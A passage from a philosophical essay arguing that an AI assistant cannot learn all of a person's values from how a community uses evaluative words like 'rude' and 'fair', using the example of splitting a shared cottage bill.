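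McDowell's argument is controversial, however. He aimed it at non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs, and Blomberg (2007) argues in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* that it assumes too much about what non-cognitivists are committed to. That objection could succeed even if an outsider does need to grasp a community's attitudes to follow its usage. A more direct challenge is that people may apply "rude" according to a very complicated pattern of tone, timing and status that a system could learn from millions of examples. But a system that had learned this pattern well enough to judge new cases might be hard to distinguish from one with a model of what people object to.

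An assistant could understand such words perfectly and still miss much of what people value. Suppose Ruth rents a cottage with three friends and asks her assistant to divide the bill fairly. One friend stayed two nights instead of four, another had the tiny room, and a third has just lost her job. The assistant could charge everyone the same, or charge by the night, by the room or by what each can afford. English usage rules out charging one friend the whole bill just because she is absent, but it allows any of these options. People who agree on what "fair" means can still disagree about how much each consideration should count. Anyone who thinks that values include such priorities will deny that usage can reveal all of a person's values. Talk of shared values can also hide these differences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the tech industry for marketing alignment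 as "benefiting humanity" without acknowledging how diverse human experience is.

The assistant could look up how most people divide such bills, but Ruth might not accept the answer. When a doctor told Bert that arthritis occurs only in joints, he gave up his belief. If somebody told Ruth that most people call an equal split fair, she could reply that most people are wrong without misusing the word. She would probably accept correction only for a gross mistake, such as using "fair" to mean "quick". So people tend to be least willing to defer to one another on the words that reveal most about their community's values. The community argument relies on deference to get from one person's request to other people's usage, and on evaluative words to get from usage to values, but there seem to be few words that reveal much about values and on which people also readily defer.

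An assistant dividing the bill should still find out what the other three think is fair because they will be paying too, even though their opinions don't determine what Ruth asked for.
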